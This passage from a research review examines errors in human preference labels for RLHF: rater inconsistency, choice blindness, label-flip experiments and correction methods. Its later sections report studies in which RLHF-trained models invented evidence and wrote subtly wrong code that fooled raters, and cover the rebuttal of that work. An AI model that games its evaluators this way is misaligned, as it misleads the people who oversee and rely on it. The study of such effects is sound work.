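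Ghafouri and colleagues argue that symmetric noise alone doesn't explain why the inconsistent raters were lenient. But the limits of the scale could also make these raters look lenient. If a prompt deserves a score of 90 out of 100, a careless rater can score it at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low. Careless raters would then look lenient on the worst prompts even if their views weren't lenient, and removing them would remove noise.

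The filter could also remove careful people, because the ratio compares scores for different prompts. Someone who gives every prompt about weapons 90 and every prompt about privacy 30 has a ratio of 0 in both themes, which counts as perfect consistency, while someone who separates the harmless privacy questions from the dangerous ones has a higher ratio. A person who thinks most requests are harmless and a few are terrible may look inconsistent for the same reason.

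Raters' age, politics, education and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. The filter is therefore unlikely to remove one recognisable group, but it may still remove lenient people from every group. Repeating identical prompts would test this. A person with an unusual view should give the same unusual score twice, while a careless rater often won't, so a filter based on repeats would exclude fewer minority opinions. Until somebody runs that comparison, the 18.6% is evidence that verdicts depend on whose ratings count, but not that the filtered verdicts are better.

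### Defending the rejected answer

Wu tested whether raters notice when somebody changes the record of their choice. Psychologists call failing to notice such a change "choice blindness". In the original choice blindness experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters sometimes swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time.

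Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's collection. After some choices, Wu showed them a single answer on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, this was the answer the person had just rejected. In 91.0% of these 200 trials, the written reason contained no objection (95% interval 86.2% to 94.2%). The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the trials as independent when each person contributed four. Eleven people made all 18 objections.

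One pair of answers explained why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The participant chose the answer that mentioned the planet Venus, which shines brightly in the morning sky, and suggested that people had come to associate it with the Devil. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer for its "specific and accurate information" and repeated the claim about brightness as the reason.

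The participant had called a false statement accurate, and that statement came from an answer they had rejected moments earlier. This is good evidence that a written reason doesn't prove the rater checked anything. The reasons people gave for swapped answers did not differ in length or timing from their other reasons, so an employer could not have used either to identify them.

A participant could miss the swap even if the original choice was careful and reflected a real preference. The page showed only one answer, without a label, so participants had to remember the text of the rejected answer to spot the swap. A person can forget the wording of two short texts and still choose the same one again. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the reason given matched the originally chosen answer, which suggests that participants remembered what they had liked about it. Only 21.0% of the reasons clearly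 drew on the swapped-in answer. Most of the rest were too vague to trace to either, such as "Good response. I like it".

Nine participants noticed the swap but raised no objection during the task, then described it in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu replies that the label in the data is the same whether a rater misses the swap or notices it and says nothing. That is true of a swapped record, but rating companies don't normally swap records.

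The two answers in each pair may also have been similar in quality. Participants agreed with Anthropic's original labels only 56.1% of the time, and Wu required little difference in wording between the two answers. People might object more often if the swap replaced a good answer with an obviously bad one. The study is a small preprint by a single author, and nobody has yet repeated it with professional raters or with both answers in view.

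Wu did not ask participants to choose between the same pairs again, which would have directly tested whether they stood by their choices. In earlier work on faces, people's later choices shifted towards the face they had been led to believe they preferred. If the same happens with answers, showing a rater a wrong record of her choice could change her preference, but her original label would already be in the training data.

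### Choosing again after a delay

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a repeat test, which Wu's experiment lacks. Only ten people took part. They compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then compared the same answers again three days later. They preferred the same answer only 68.0% of the time, even though the researchers had picked pairs whose answers differed substantially. The rate was 73.9% when people had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". This difference fits the idea that stronger preferences are more stable, but with only 75 comparisons it could be due to chance.

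A rate of 68% may be better than it sounds, because a rater can lean towards one answer without choosing it every time. Suppose she picks it with probability p each time she sees the pair. She then makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², the formula for agreement between two raters, which gives 68% when p is 0.8. When p is 0.75, she repeats her choice only 62.5% of the time, but Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a preference this weak can be worth training on. A reward model can represent it as a score difference of about 1.1.

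The same 68% could come from a much worse mixture, in which raters have a firm preference on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. Nearly two thirds of the labels would then contain no information about what the raters want. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because in both, people would make the same choice all three times on 52% of pairs. Researchers would have to check whether changed answers cluster on particular pairs, and whether raters called those pairs close.

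Some changed answers are moves between a preference and a tie rather than reversals. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* let people answer "about the same" and counted a move to that option as a change. When the students recruited by Dsouza and Kovatchev rated the same pairs in two formats at different times, their verdicts differed in 40% of pairs but favoured opposite answers in only 12%. In the other 28%, the student had a preference in one format and none in the other. Most of the changes were therefore about whether there was a difference worth reporting, though the format had changed as well as the date.

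Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that people probably choose consistently when one answer is clearly better. Asking a narrower question may also make ratings more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two model answers were on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases and for similarity in meaning in 19 of 24, and no rating changed by more than one point. Judging similarity is a different task from choosing the better answer, so this shows only that people can rate consistently when they know what to look for.

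Value judgements are a harder case. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had people decide which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated some comparisons in later sessions. Answers changed enough that the paper warns against building such choices into AI tools. It also examined whether unstable choices were associated with quick answers, the number of differences between the patients, or how hard the person found the decision. Researchers could analyse preference datasets the same way, since changes that follow quick answers would suggest haste, and changes on hard cases would suggest a real dilemma.

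None of these repeat tests can identify premature acceptance, because none had gold labels to show which of the two choices was right. A study could test for it using pairs with a known error in one answer. After a delay, one group of raters would choose again, while a second group would first look up the disputed fact or argue for the answer they had rejected. If premature acceptance caused the original mistakes, the second group would switch from wrong answers to right ones far more often than the reverse, and more often than the first group. Equal switching in both directions would suggest slips or missing preferences. If hardly anyone switched, the raters who chose wrongly would be standing by their choices, because they couldn't find the error or didn't think it mattered.

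### Why different raters choose differently

Many disagreements between raters may come from lasting differences in taste, in which case each rater's label could be stable. *Diverging Preferences* makes the best case for this. It examines disputed pairs from HelpSteer2 and from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair and disagreed on 39% of pairs. It lists ten causes of disagreement, several of which could apply to the same pair.

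Raters' differing tastes for length and detail were the most common cause of disagreement, contributing to 38% of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Layout contributed to 20% and 32%, prompts with more than one reading to 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers to 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than rater error.

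The researchers identified the causes of disagreement by examining the pairs of answers, and three of them agreed only moderately on which causes applied (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). When two answers differ in length, raters may still have disagreed about them for another reason. A rater who chose the shorter answer may have a lasting preference for brevity, or may have been in a hurry that day. Repeating the comparisons later would help, because raters with a lasting preference should choose the shorter answer again.

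The error figures are also a poor measure of how often raters accept wrong answers, because the analysis covered only disputed pairs and so left out any on which every rater approved the same wrong answer.

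## Whether rating errors cancel out in the training data

Random errors in a large set of labels can average out, but errors that many raters share do not. Researchers have partly tested this by deliberately flipping labels and measuring what a reward model still learns.

### Why random flips leave the order intact

Let P be the probability that a rater chooses answer a over answer b when she doesn't slip, and let e be the probability that a slip flips her label. A label favours a either because the rater meant a and didn't slip, or because she meant b and did:

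share of labels for a = (1 − e) · P + e · (1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e) · P

Subtracting one half from both sides gives:

share of labels for a − ½ = (1 − 2e) · (P − ½)

If the flip rate e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so answer a gets most of the labels whenever P is above one half. With P at 80% and a flip rate of 20%, a gets 68% of the labels. The flips cut its lead over an even split from 30 points to 18. With enough labels, the better answer in every pair still gets the majority.

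Flipped labels shrink the score differences between answers. If 20% of labels are flipped, an answer that would have won 80% of its comparisons wins only 68%, which lowers the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula from 1.39 to 0.75. The largest differences shrink the most, because even an answer that would have won every comparison now wins only 80%.

### Correcting the penalty

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues undo this distortion by changing the penalty. Let L(a over b) be the usual penalty when the label favours a, which is −log(sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))) for a reward model. They replace it with:

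corrected penalty = [ (1 − e) · L(a over b) − e · L(b over a) ] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose the rater truly prefers a. With probability 1 − e the label is correct, and training uses the penalty above. With probability e the label is flipped, and training uses the same expression with a and b exchanged. On average, L(b over a) has a weight of −e(1 − e) from the correct labels and +e(1 − e) from the flipped ones, which cancel. L(a over b) has a weight of (1 − e)² − e², which equals 1 − 2e and cancels the denominator. The average penalty is therefore the same as it would be with error-free labels.

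The reward model that scored the Suez answers 1.2 and 0.4 had a penalty of 0.37 for the label A and 1.17 for the label B. With e at 0.2, the corrected penalties are 0.10 and 1.44. If the rater truly prefers B, the label is B 80% of the time and A 20% of the time, so the average corrected penalty is 0.8 × 1.44 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 1.17, which equals the original penalty for B.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the number of pairs needed for a given quality of result grows roughly in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. Compared with data that has no flipped labels, that means 1.6 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 10%, about 6 times as many at 30%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

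In one test, a model learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a separate program scored the results. With 40% of labels flipped, a corrected version of DPO scored 0.99, the same as training on clean labels, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88. Correcting the reward model's loss raised RLHF's score from 0.78 to 0.94. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) tests another family of noise-resistant losses on pairs of handwritten digits, again with labels flipped at random.

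Outside such experiments, nobody knows the error rate, e. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried several values on Anthropic's collection and got the best results by assuming 10%. Wu puts the error rate in the same collection at 10% to 15%, citing the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and raters. If both groups were equally accurate and erred independently, that agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%. By the formula for the number of pairs, training needs less than twice as much data at a 10% error rate as it does with clean labels, and about 20 times as much at 39%.

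### How much random flipping reward models tolerate

Reward models tolerate many randomly flipped labels, even without a correction. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained four kinds of reward model on four public datasets. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. As the researchers flipped more labels, the models' predictions moved towards 50% rather than favouring the wrong response, as the formula predicts.

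These percentages overstate how robust the models are, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A model that fell from 65% accuracy to 52% would have kept 80% of its accuracy, but its advantage over guessing would have shrunk from 15 points to 2. The researchers also measured accuracy against held-out labels from the same datasets. If raters had made the same mistake in both the training and held-out labels, a reward model that learned the mistake would have been marked correct for repeating it.

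In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested how rating errors affect a trained language model. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, flipped some of them, and used the result to train a smaller model to write summaries and chat replies. They then measured the win rate, which is how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model they started from. When less than 30% of the preferences were flipped, each extra 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%.

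*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar gradual decline on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 ratings. A reward model scored 0.804 on a standard test with 25% random labels, 0.722 with 75%, and 0.532, close to guessing, with 100%. Some random labels are right by luck, so 75% random labels do less harm than 75% flipped labels would. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that results still follow a trend its theory predicts, the square root of a logarithm, when 33.6% of 300,000 labels differ from their noiseless versions, though with a slightly looser fit. The paper's explanation is that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

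This is good evidence that errors cancel under the conditions the experimenters created, but none of them made raters' errors favour a particular kind of answer. Gao and colleagues found that three types of noise did about equal harm at the same rate. In two of the three, errors were more common when the answers were close in quality. But even on these close pairs, the simulated rater was more likely to choose the better answer than the worse one, so the errors could still cancel.

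### Pairs on which most raters are wrong

The formula gives a different result when e is above one half for some pairs. Suppose that on 80% of pairs each rater is right 75% of the time. On the other 20%, one answer is fluent but wrong, like answer A about the Suez Canal, and each rater is right only 40% of the time. A single label is then right 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 40% = 68% of the time. If several raters judge each pair independently and the majority decides, accuracy changes as follows.

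| Raters per pair | Clear pairs | Misleading pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | 68% |
| 5 | 90% | 32% | 78% |
| 25 | over 99% | 15% | 83% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Using the majority label from five raters raises overall accuracy by ten points but makes the labels on misleading pairs worse, which the overall figure doesn't show. With very many raters, the majority is wrong on every misleading pair, and overall accuracy also drops slightly.

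Voting also raises the share of errors that come from misleading pairs, from 38% with single labels to 62% with five raters. If the company kept only the pairs on which all five raters agreed, about 92% of the remaining labels would be right, but 95% of the wrong ones would come from misleading pairs. The errors on misleading pairs all favour fluent answers, so a reward model can learn that preference.

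A reward model averages over similar pairs, so collecting only one label per pair doesn't avoid the problem. If 60% of labels on misleading pairs favour the fluent answer, and the reward model can't detect the factual error, it will fit those labels best by scoring the fluent answer higher.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate flip rate for each pair instead of assuming that all pairs have the same one. The estimate uses the length of the answers, how predictable the text is to the language model, and how far apart the model scores the two answers. When the estimate is above one half, the method trains the model towards the answer labelled as rejected, which a method with one flip rate for the whole dataset cannot do.

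None of the three features measures whether an answer is true, and their values don't depend on which answer the rater chose. The method can therefore learn that raters make more mistakes when answers are long or closely matched, but not that labels favouring confident answers are more likely to be wrong than labels against them.

No choice of features lets a developer tell from the labels alone whether raters preferred an answer or chose it by mistake. Suppose 60% of labels favour answer A. Every rater may have wanted the accurate answer but been misled 60% of the time (P = 0, e = 0.6), or 60% of raters may have preferred A and no rater made an error (P = 0.6, e = 0). The formula gives 60% in both cases, so collecting more labels of the same kind won't distinguish them. The developer needs information from outside the labels, such as the date the canal opened or an assumption about what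 raters value.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu tested how a reward model's performance changes as labeling errors increase. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's collection, then trained two models, DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion. Wu repeated each condition with several random starting points and tested every model on the same 8,552 pairs.

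Wu measured accuracy, meaning how often the model scored the chosen answer higher, and the reward margin, meaning how much higher it scored that answer on average. According to a curve fitted to the results, the margin halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy changed little at first. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%.

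Wu concludes that a company watching only accuracy would miss the damage. But much of the lost margin is the harmless shrinking that the formula predicts. If raters prefer an answer 70% of the time, flipping 10% of the ratings should reduce the score difference from 0.85 to 0.66 without changing which answer is ahead. For nearly equal answers, the difference should halve at a flip rate of 25%, which lies between Wu's two figures. If flips only halved every score, a developer could compensate by halving β, the weight that keeps the language model near its starting point.

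Changes in the order of answers matter more. At 10% flips, DeBERTa reversed its verdict on 11% of test pairs compared with the model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by less than one point, nearly as many reversals must have gone towards the human label as away from it. The correlation between an answer's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at 30% flips, so the weaker signal seems to have left the model more dependent on length. (Wu's figure of 0.39 at 50% flips is a correlation between ranks. The ordinary correlation there was 0.15, no higher than with the original labels.)

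### Flipping the closest pairs

Wu also tested swapping 30% of the labels, chosen by the size of each pair's margin. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, while swapping those on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both models. DeBERTa's predictions changed on 23% of test pairs after the largest-margin swaps and on 40% after the smallest-margin swaps, close to the 44% that resulted from flipping half of all labels at random.

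This is the best evidence in Wu's study that the pattern of errors matters as well as their number. It seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that noise concentrated on close pairs does no extra harm, but their simulated raters were never worse than a coin toss on those pairs, whereas Wu reversed every label. Real raters probably fall between the two on pairs that are hard to judge. Wu argues that weak preferences are the most open to distortion, but the evidence for that comes from AI judges, not people.

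The reason for the difference is less certain. Wu suggests that a reward model learns most from close pairs. But training changes the model most when a label contradicts a confident prediction, so reversed labels on clear pairs should also do considerable harm.

Two other projects flipped a similar share of labels and got better results. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the lowest "preference strength" harmed its reward model, and that flipping their labels improved it. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all of Anthropic's labels and then flipped the 25% that contradicted the model's predictions. DPO on the flipped labels beat the starting model 55.7% of the time, up from 51.0% with the original labels. Wu describes the hard pairs as ambiguous, which suggests that they were near ties, whereas some of the labels *RLTHF* flipped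 were probably mistakes.

### Choosing the best of many answers

Wu tested whether reward models trained on flipped labels select worse answers. The test used best-of-N, which means generating N answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Reward models trained with different amounts of label flipping selected from these answers, and the reward model trained on the original labels graded the selections.

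With the original labels, choosing the best answer raised the average grade by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose, and at 50% it was about zero. Apart from chance variation, it had to be zero there, because when e is one half, 1 − 2e is zero and every answer gets half the labels whatever P is, so the labels contain no information about which answer is better.

Wu also points out that every damaged model's own scores kept rising with N, which gave an illusion of improvement. The scores would rise under any scoring rule, even a random one, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of four. The result is still a useful warning against judging a model by the score it was selected to maximise.

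The grader in this experiment was trained on labels from Anthropic's raters. If those raters favoured fluent errors, the grader probably also scored choosing such errors as an improvement. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding random label flips to the errors already in the data, but it can't show how serious those existing errors are.

### Preferences that reward models don't share with people

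The argument about misleading pairs assumes that a reward model copies what most raters prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models can also favour things that people dislike. The paper studied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness.

For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add it, and then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites isolates the feature better than comparing a rewrite with the original, because GPT-4o has edited both. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs per feature, and the majority decided. Four reward models, all trained on a public collection called Skywork, then scored the same pairs.

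Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Overall, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons.

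Reward models could learn from labels to prefer features such as lists or jargon even if raters didn't care about the features themselves. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, answers with a list won 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, and answers with jargon won 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Raters may have chosen answers with more jargon because those answers also tended to contain more information. Technical words are probably easier for a reward model to detect than useful information, so the model partly rewards the words themselves. Adding jargon without adding information can then raise an answer's score even though people see no improvement.

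Comparing scores can also turn a slight preference into a consistent choice. A 54.4% win rate corresponds to a score difference of only 0.18. If two answers were identical apart from jargon, a reward model that added exactly 0.18 for jargon would always score the one with jargon higher. The real reward models were far less consistent, presumably because the rewrites also changed other things.

This explanation fits jargon best, since people slightly favoured jargon in the training pairs and disliked it in the test. It fits length and vagueness less well, because their correlation with human choices was about the same in the training sample as in the test. The training labels therefore show no preference for either that the reward models could have exaggerated. The models may have learned other features that often accompany long or vague answers.

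The human judgments are also uncertain. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions needed expertise. For length, the reported agreement between raters was 71.9%, but the calculation counts a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement, so the figure can't fall below 67%. Three raters choosing at random between the two versions would average 75%. Individual verdicts on length were therefore unreliable, but the overall preference for the shorter version is too large to be due to chance.

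Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain more of an unwanted feature. The reward model's disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. The changes for the other three features were small enough that they could be due to chance. A developer could treat factual errors the same way by inserting a false date into rejected answers, but the reward model would also need some way to detect that a date is false.

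Readers can at least notice padding and vagueness in the trained model's answers, because people dislike both, but they can't notice the errors that raters share with the reward model.

### More labels, gold items and lower weights

Companies have three common ways to clean up raters' labels. All three remove some random error, but they need outside information to remove errors that raters share.

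Collecting several labels per pair reduces slips, as in the invented example, but five labels per pair cost as much as labeling five times as many pairs once. The extra labels are more valuable if the company also uses them to find doubtful pairs. In the same example, raters split three to two on 58% of misleading pairs and 35% of clear ones. If an expert who was always right decided every such split, overall accuracy would rise from 78% to 92%, and accuracy on misleading pairs from 32% to 66%. The expert would have to review 40% of all pairs, and would still not see the misleading pairs on which four or five raters had agreed on the wrong answer.

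Gold items help a company find out which raters to trust only if raters differ and the items include the kind of mistake in question. Suppose the 40% accuracy on misleading pairs is an average over two groups. One rater in five looks things up and is right 90% of the time, while the rest are right 27.5% of the time. A majority vote would usually overrule the careful raters. A test of ten misleading gold items with a pass mark of seven would admit about 99% of the careful raters and fewer than 1% of the others. Ten clear items would not separate the groups if both did equally well on them.

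Gold labels must also come from people who have checked the facts. If a company uses the majority vote of ordinary raters instead, the test will fail raters who look up the correct answer when the majority is wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends fact-checking, expert labels and answers grounded in retrieved sources where raters favour fluent wrong answers. For labels that drift over time, it recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Ghafouri and colleagues tried filtering out inconsistent raters, which needs no gold labels but keeps raters who are consistently misled.

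The third method is to give suspicious labels less weight, remove them, or flip them. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) is based on the idea that a model which has learned the true pattern will assign flipped labels a very low probability, so a developer can identify them and limit their influence. A milder version, label smoothing, trains the model to be less than certain of every label. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reports that smoothing helped its reward model. In the film-review test by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, smoothing also improved results with a reward model but worsened them with DPO. Gao and colleagues found that discarding low-confidence pairs helped against some types of noise, while stronger general restraints on training did not.

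Methods of this kind score each label by how well it fits the others, which works when most labels on similar pairs are right. When most are wrong, these methods discount or reverse the label from a rater who checked the answer, much as NVIDIA's filter could discard that label.

*RLTHF* flipped the labels that its reward model disputed, then used the result as the ground truth for all its other experiments. The higher win rate suggests that many of the flips improved the labels. Checking a sample of the flipped pairs against outside sources would show how many flips had replaced a correct label with a common mistake.

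## Whether training on ratings teaches models to look right

Errors in a reward model do the most damage once a developer trains a language model to score higher on it. Wen and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF can raise the automatic score (R_train) and raters' approval (R_human) while correctness (R*) hardly changes. They tested this with human raters and answer keys, but a 2026 rebuttal disputes their findings.

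### How approval can rise alone

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the best possible result of RLHF's last step. If the model could give any answer any probability, the training objective would be highest when:

new probability of an answer = old probability · e^(r/β) / Z

Here r is the answer's score, β sets the penalty for moving away from the old model, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

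In the Suez example, answer A scored 1.2 and answer B scored 0.4. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^8, or about 2,980. Suppose the old model gave A, the confident wrong answer, once in 100 replies and B, the hesitant right one, the other 99 times. The new model would give A about 97% of the time, even though the scores imply that only 69 raters in 100 would prefer it to B.

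Suppose also that raters who see one answer at a time approve A, the wrong answer, 70% of the time and B, the correct one, 50% of the time. Approval would rise from 50% to 69%, and the share of correct replies would fall from 99% to 3%. Real training only approximates this solution, and the shift can be much smaller. If correct answers had scored higher, the same arithmetic would show the model becoming more accurate.

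### An experiment with answer keys

Wen and colleagues used a reading task and a programming task. The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model had to choose one of two answers and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, where each problem has 34 automatic tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. They started with two small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming.

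The reading task used two reward models. One was trained on evaluators' verdicts on arguments about the passages. The other was trained on votes from ChatbotArena, a website where users enter their own prompts and pick the better of two answers.

For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they observed how raters worked in a pilot study. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, defined as the two that the starting model's programs passed most often. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts (0.59) nearly as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

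The researchers then recruited people to judge answers to 250 questions per task. After ten practice items, they dropped raters who did badly, including some who simply agreed with the model, and kept 35 of 45 for reading and 10 of 20 for programming. The reading raters had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The programming raters, who were students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run each program on their own tests. Raters did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

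| | Reading, reward from evaluators | Reading, reward from ChatbotArena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three set-ups. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it failed. With the evaluators' reward, raters were wrong more often than chance. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three set-ups. The programming result is the least statistically certain (p = 0.049) because it comes from ten people.

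Raters checked the model's answers at least as much after RLHF as before. On the reading task they used the full three minutes in both cases. On programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In the formula for missed errors, d fell and c did not. The experiment is therefore mainly about wrong answers that raters accept after checking, and less about answers they accept without checking.

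### How the raters were misled

The raters' written reasons show what their checks missed. The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but before RLHF that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model made up a passage with economic statistics, and a rater agreed with its answer because the "statement and statistics" pointed to it. The trained model also argued consistently for one answer, while the model before RLHF contradicted itself more. In one case, a rater noticed that the earlier model argued for one answer and then started supporting the other.

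Raters typically tried three to five tests, and the trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all of them. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test. The trained model's programs also had more tangled logic and fewer separate, named parts, so raters found them harder to read and relied more on their own tests.

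Raters also took the shortcut of looking for code likely to crash on unusual inputs. In a problem about a cinema clerk giving change, the model's program from before training looked two places back in the queue without checking that two people were there, and a rater spotted this at once. The trained model's program was wrong, but it had no such obvious fault and passed five of the rater's tests.

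As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the share of wrong answers that raters approved grew much less than it had under R_train. They conclude that flaws in R_train, rather than RLHF itself, taught the model to exploit raters' weaknesses. They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on their own model.

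### What the rebuttal found in the code

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) doubt that Wen and colleagues' results are strong evidence about training on paid raters' labels. They had planned to extend the experiment, but began to question it when they ran its code. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

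Their most serious objection is that the reward model was not given the passage. It received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could not check whether a quotation was real or which answer the passage supported. It could only learn which arguments sounded convincing. The human raters it stood in for did have the passage. Chandna and colleagues say the paper doesn't mention this. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs, without the passage, but the paper never discusses the omission.

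During training, the language model also saw only the first 482 tokens of each passage, roughly a tenth of the average length, because the code cut off the rest. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text was enough to settle the question, and GPT-4o judged it insufficient in 86% to 88% of cases. When the model can't find the answer in the text, it can raise its score only by arguing more convincingly.

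Rerunning the original code reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, A for some models and B for others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases. A model that always answers B is right about half the time whatever the passage says, so training had little chance of improving accuracy.

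The programming code had milder problems. It cut off the problem description in 30% to 35% of cases, so the model sometimes didn't know the full task. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

### The one experiment they reran

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the ChatbotArena reward model. They gave the full passage to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. Both Llama models were guessing at the start, but Llama 3.1 learned to read the passage because correct answers now earned more reward.

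The researchers then removed the passages again but kept the other changes. The model learned little and stayed close to chance, but reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for that pattern. The new model or the new instructions, which they did not test separately, must have had some effect.

The new instructions told the reward model which quotations matched the passage word for word and not to trust the rest. This matters because it gave the reward model a way to catch invented quotations, which were among the tricks that had fooled Wen and colleagues' raters.

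The rerun also had no human raters, so it shows that accuracy can rise a great deal under better conditions, but not whether people would find the remaining wrong answers more or less convincing than before. Chandna and colleagues tested one of the three set-ups, explaining that each run took eight expensive processors about three days.

The original authors replied that the flaws in the reward model were deliberate. They wanted to imitate a rater who has no time to check a long article, and they noted that common training software cuts off long texts and that many companies can't afford to avoid this. They also said they never prompted, trained or directly rewarded the model to deceive anyone. But the paper had presented its method as a standard RLHF pipeline, and few readers would take that to include a reward model that had no access to the text.

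The control doesn't settle this point either. Its grader had the answer key and so didn't need the passage. Compared with the main experiment, the control therefore removed both the raters' weaknesses and the grader's lack of evidence, and either change could explain why raters were fooled less.

The reading results are therefore good evidence of what a model learns when its grader can judge only the argument, but poor evidence about graders who can see the source. Some real training is closer to the first case. For example, a reward model scoring the Suez pair can't look up when the canal opened, though a large one may already have learned the date. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a similar problem with references, where an answer with real sources can't be told apart from one that only looks sourced unless somebody checks.

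The criticism weakens the programming result less. Most problem descriptions were complete, the reward came from running the program, and even Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off text explained most of the effect. The result's weakness is that the training used no human labels, only two tests meant to imitate how raters work.

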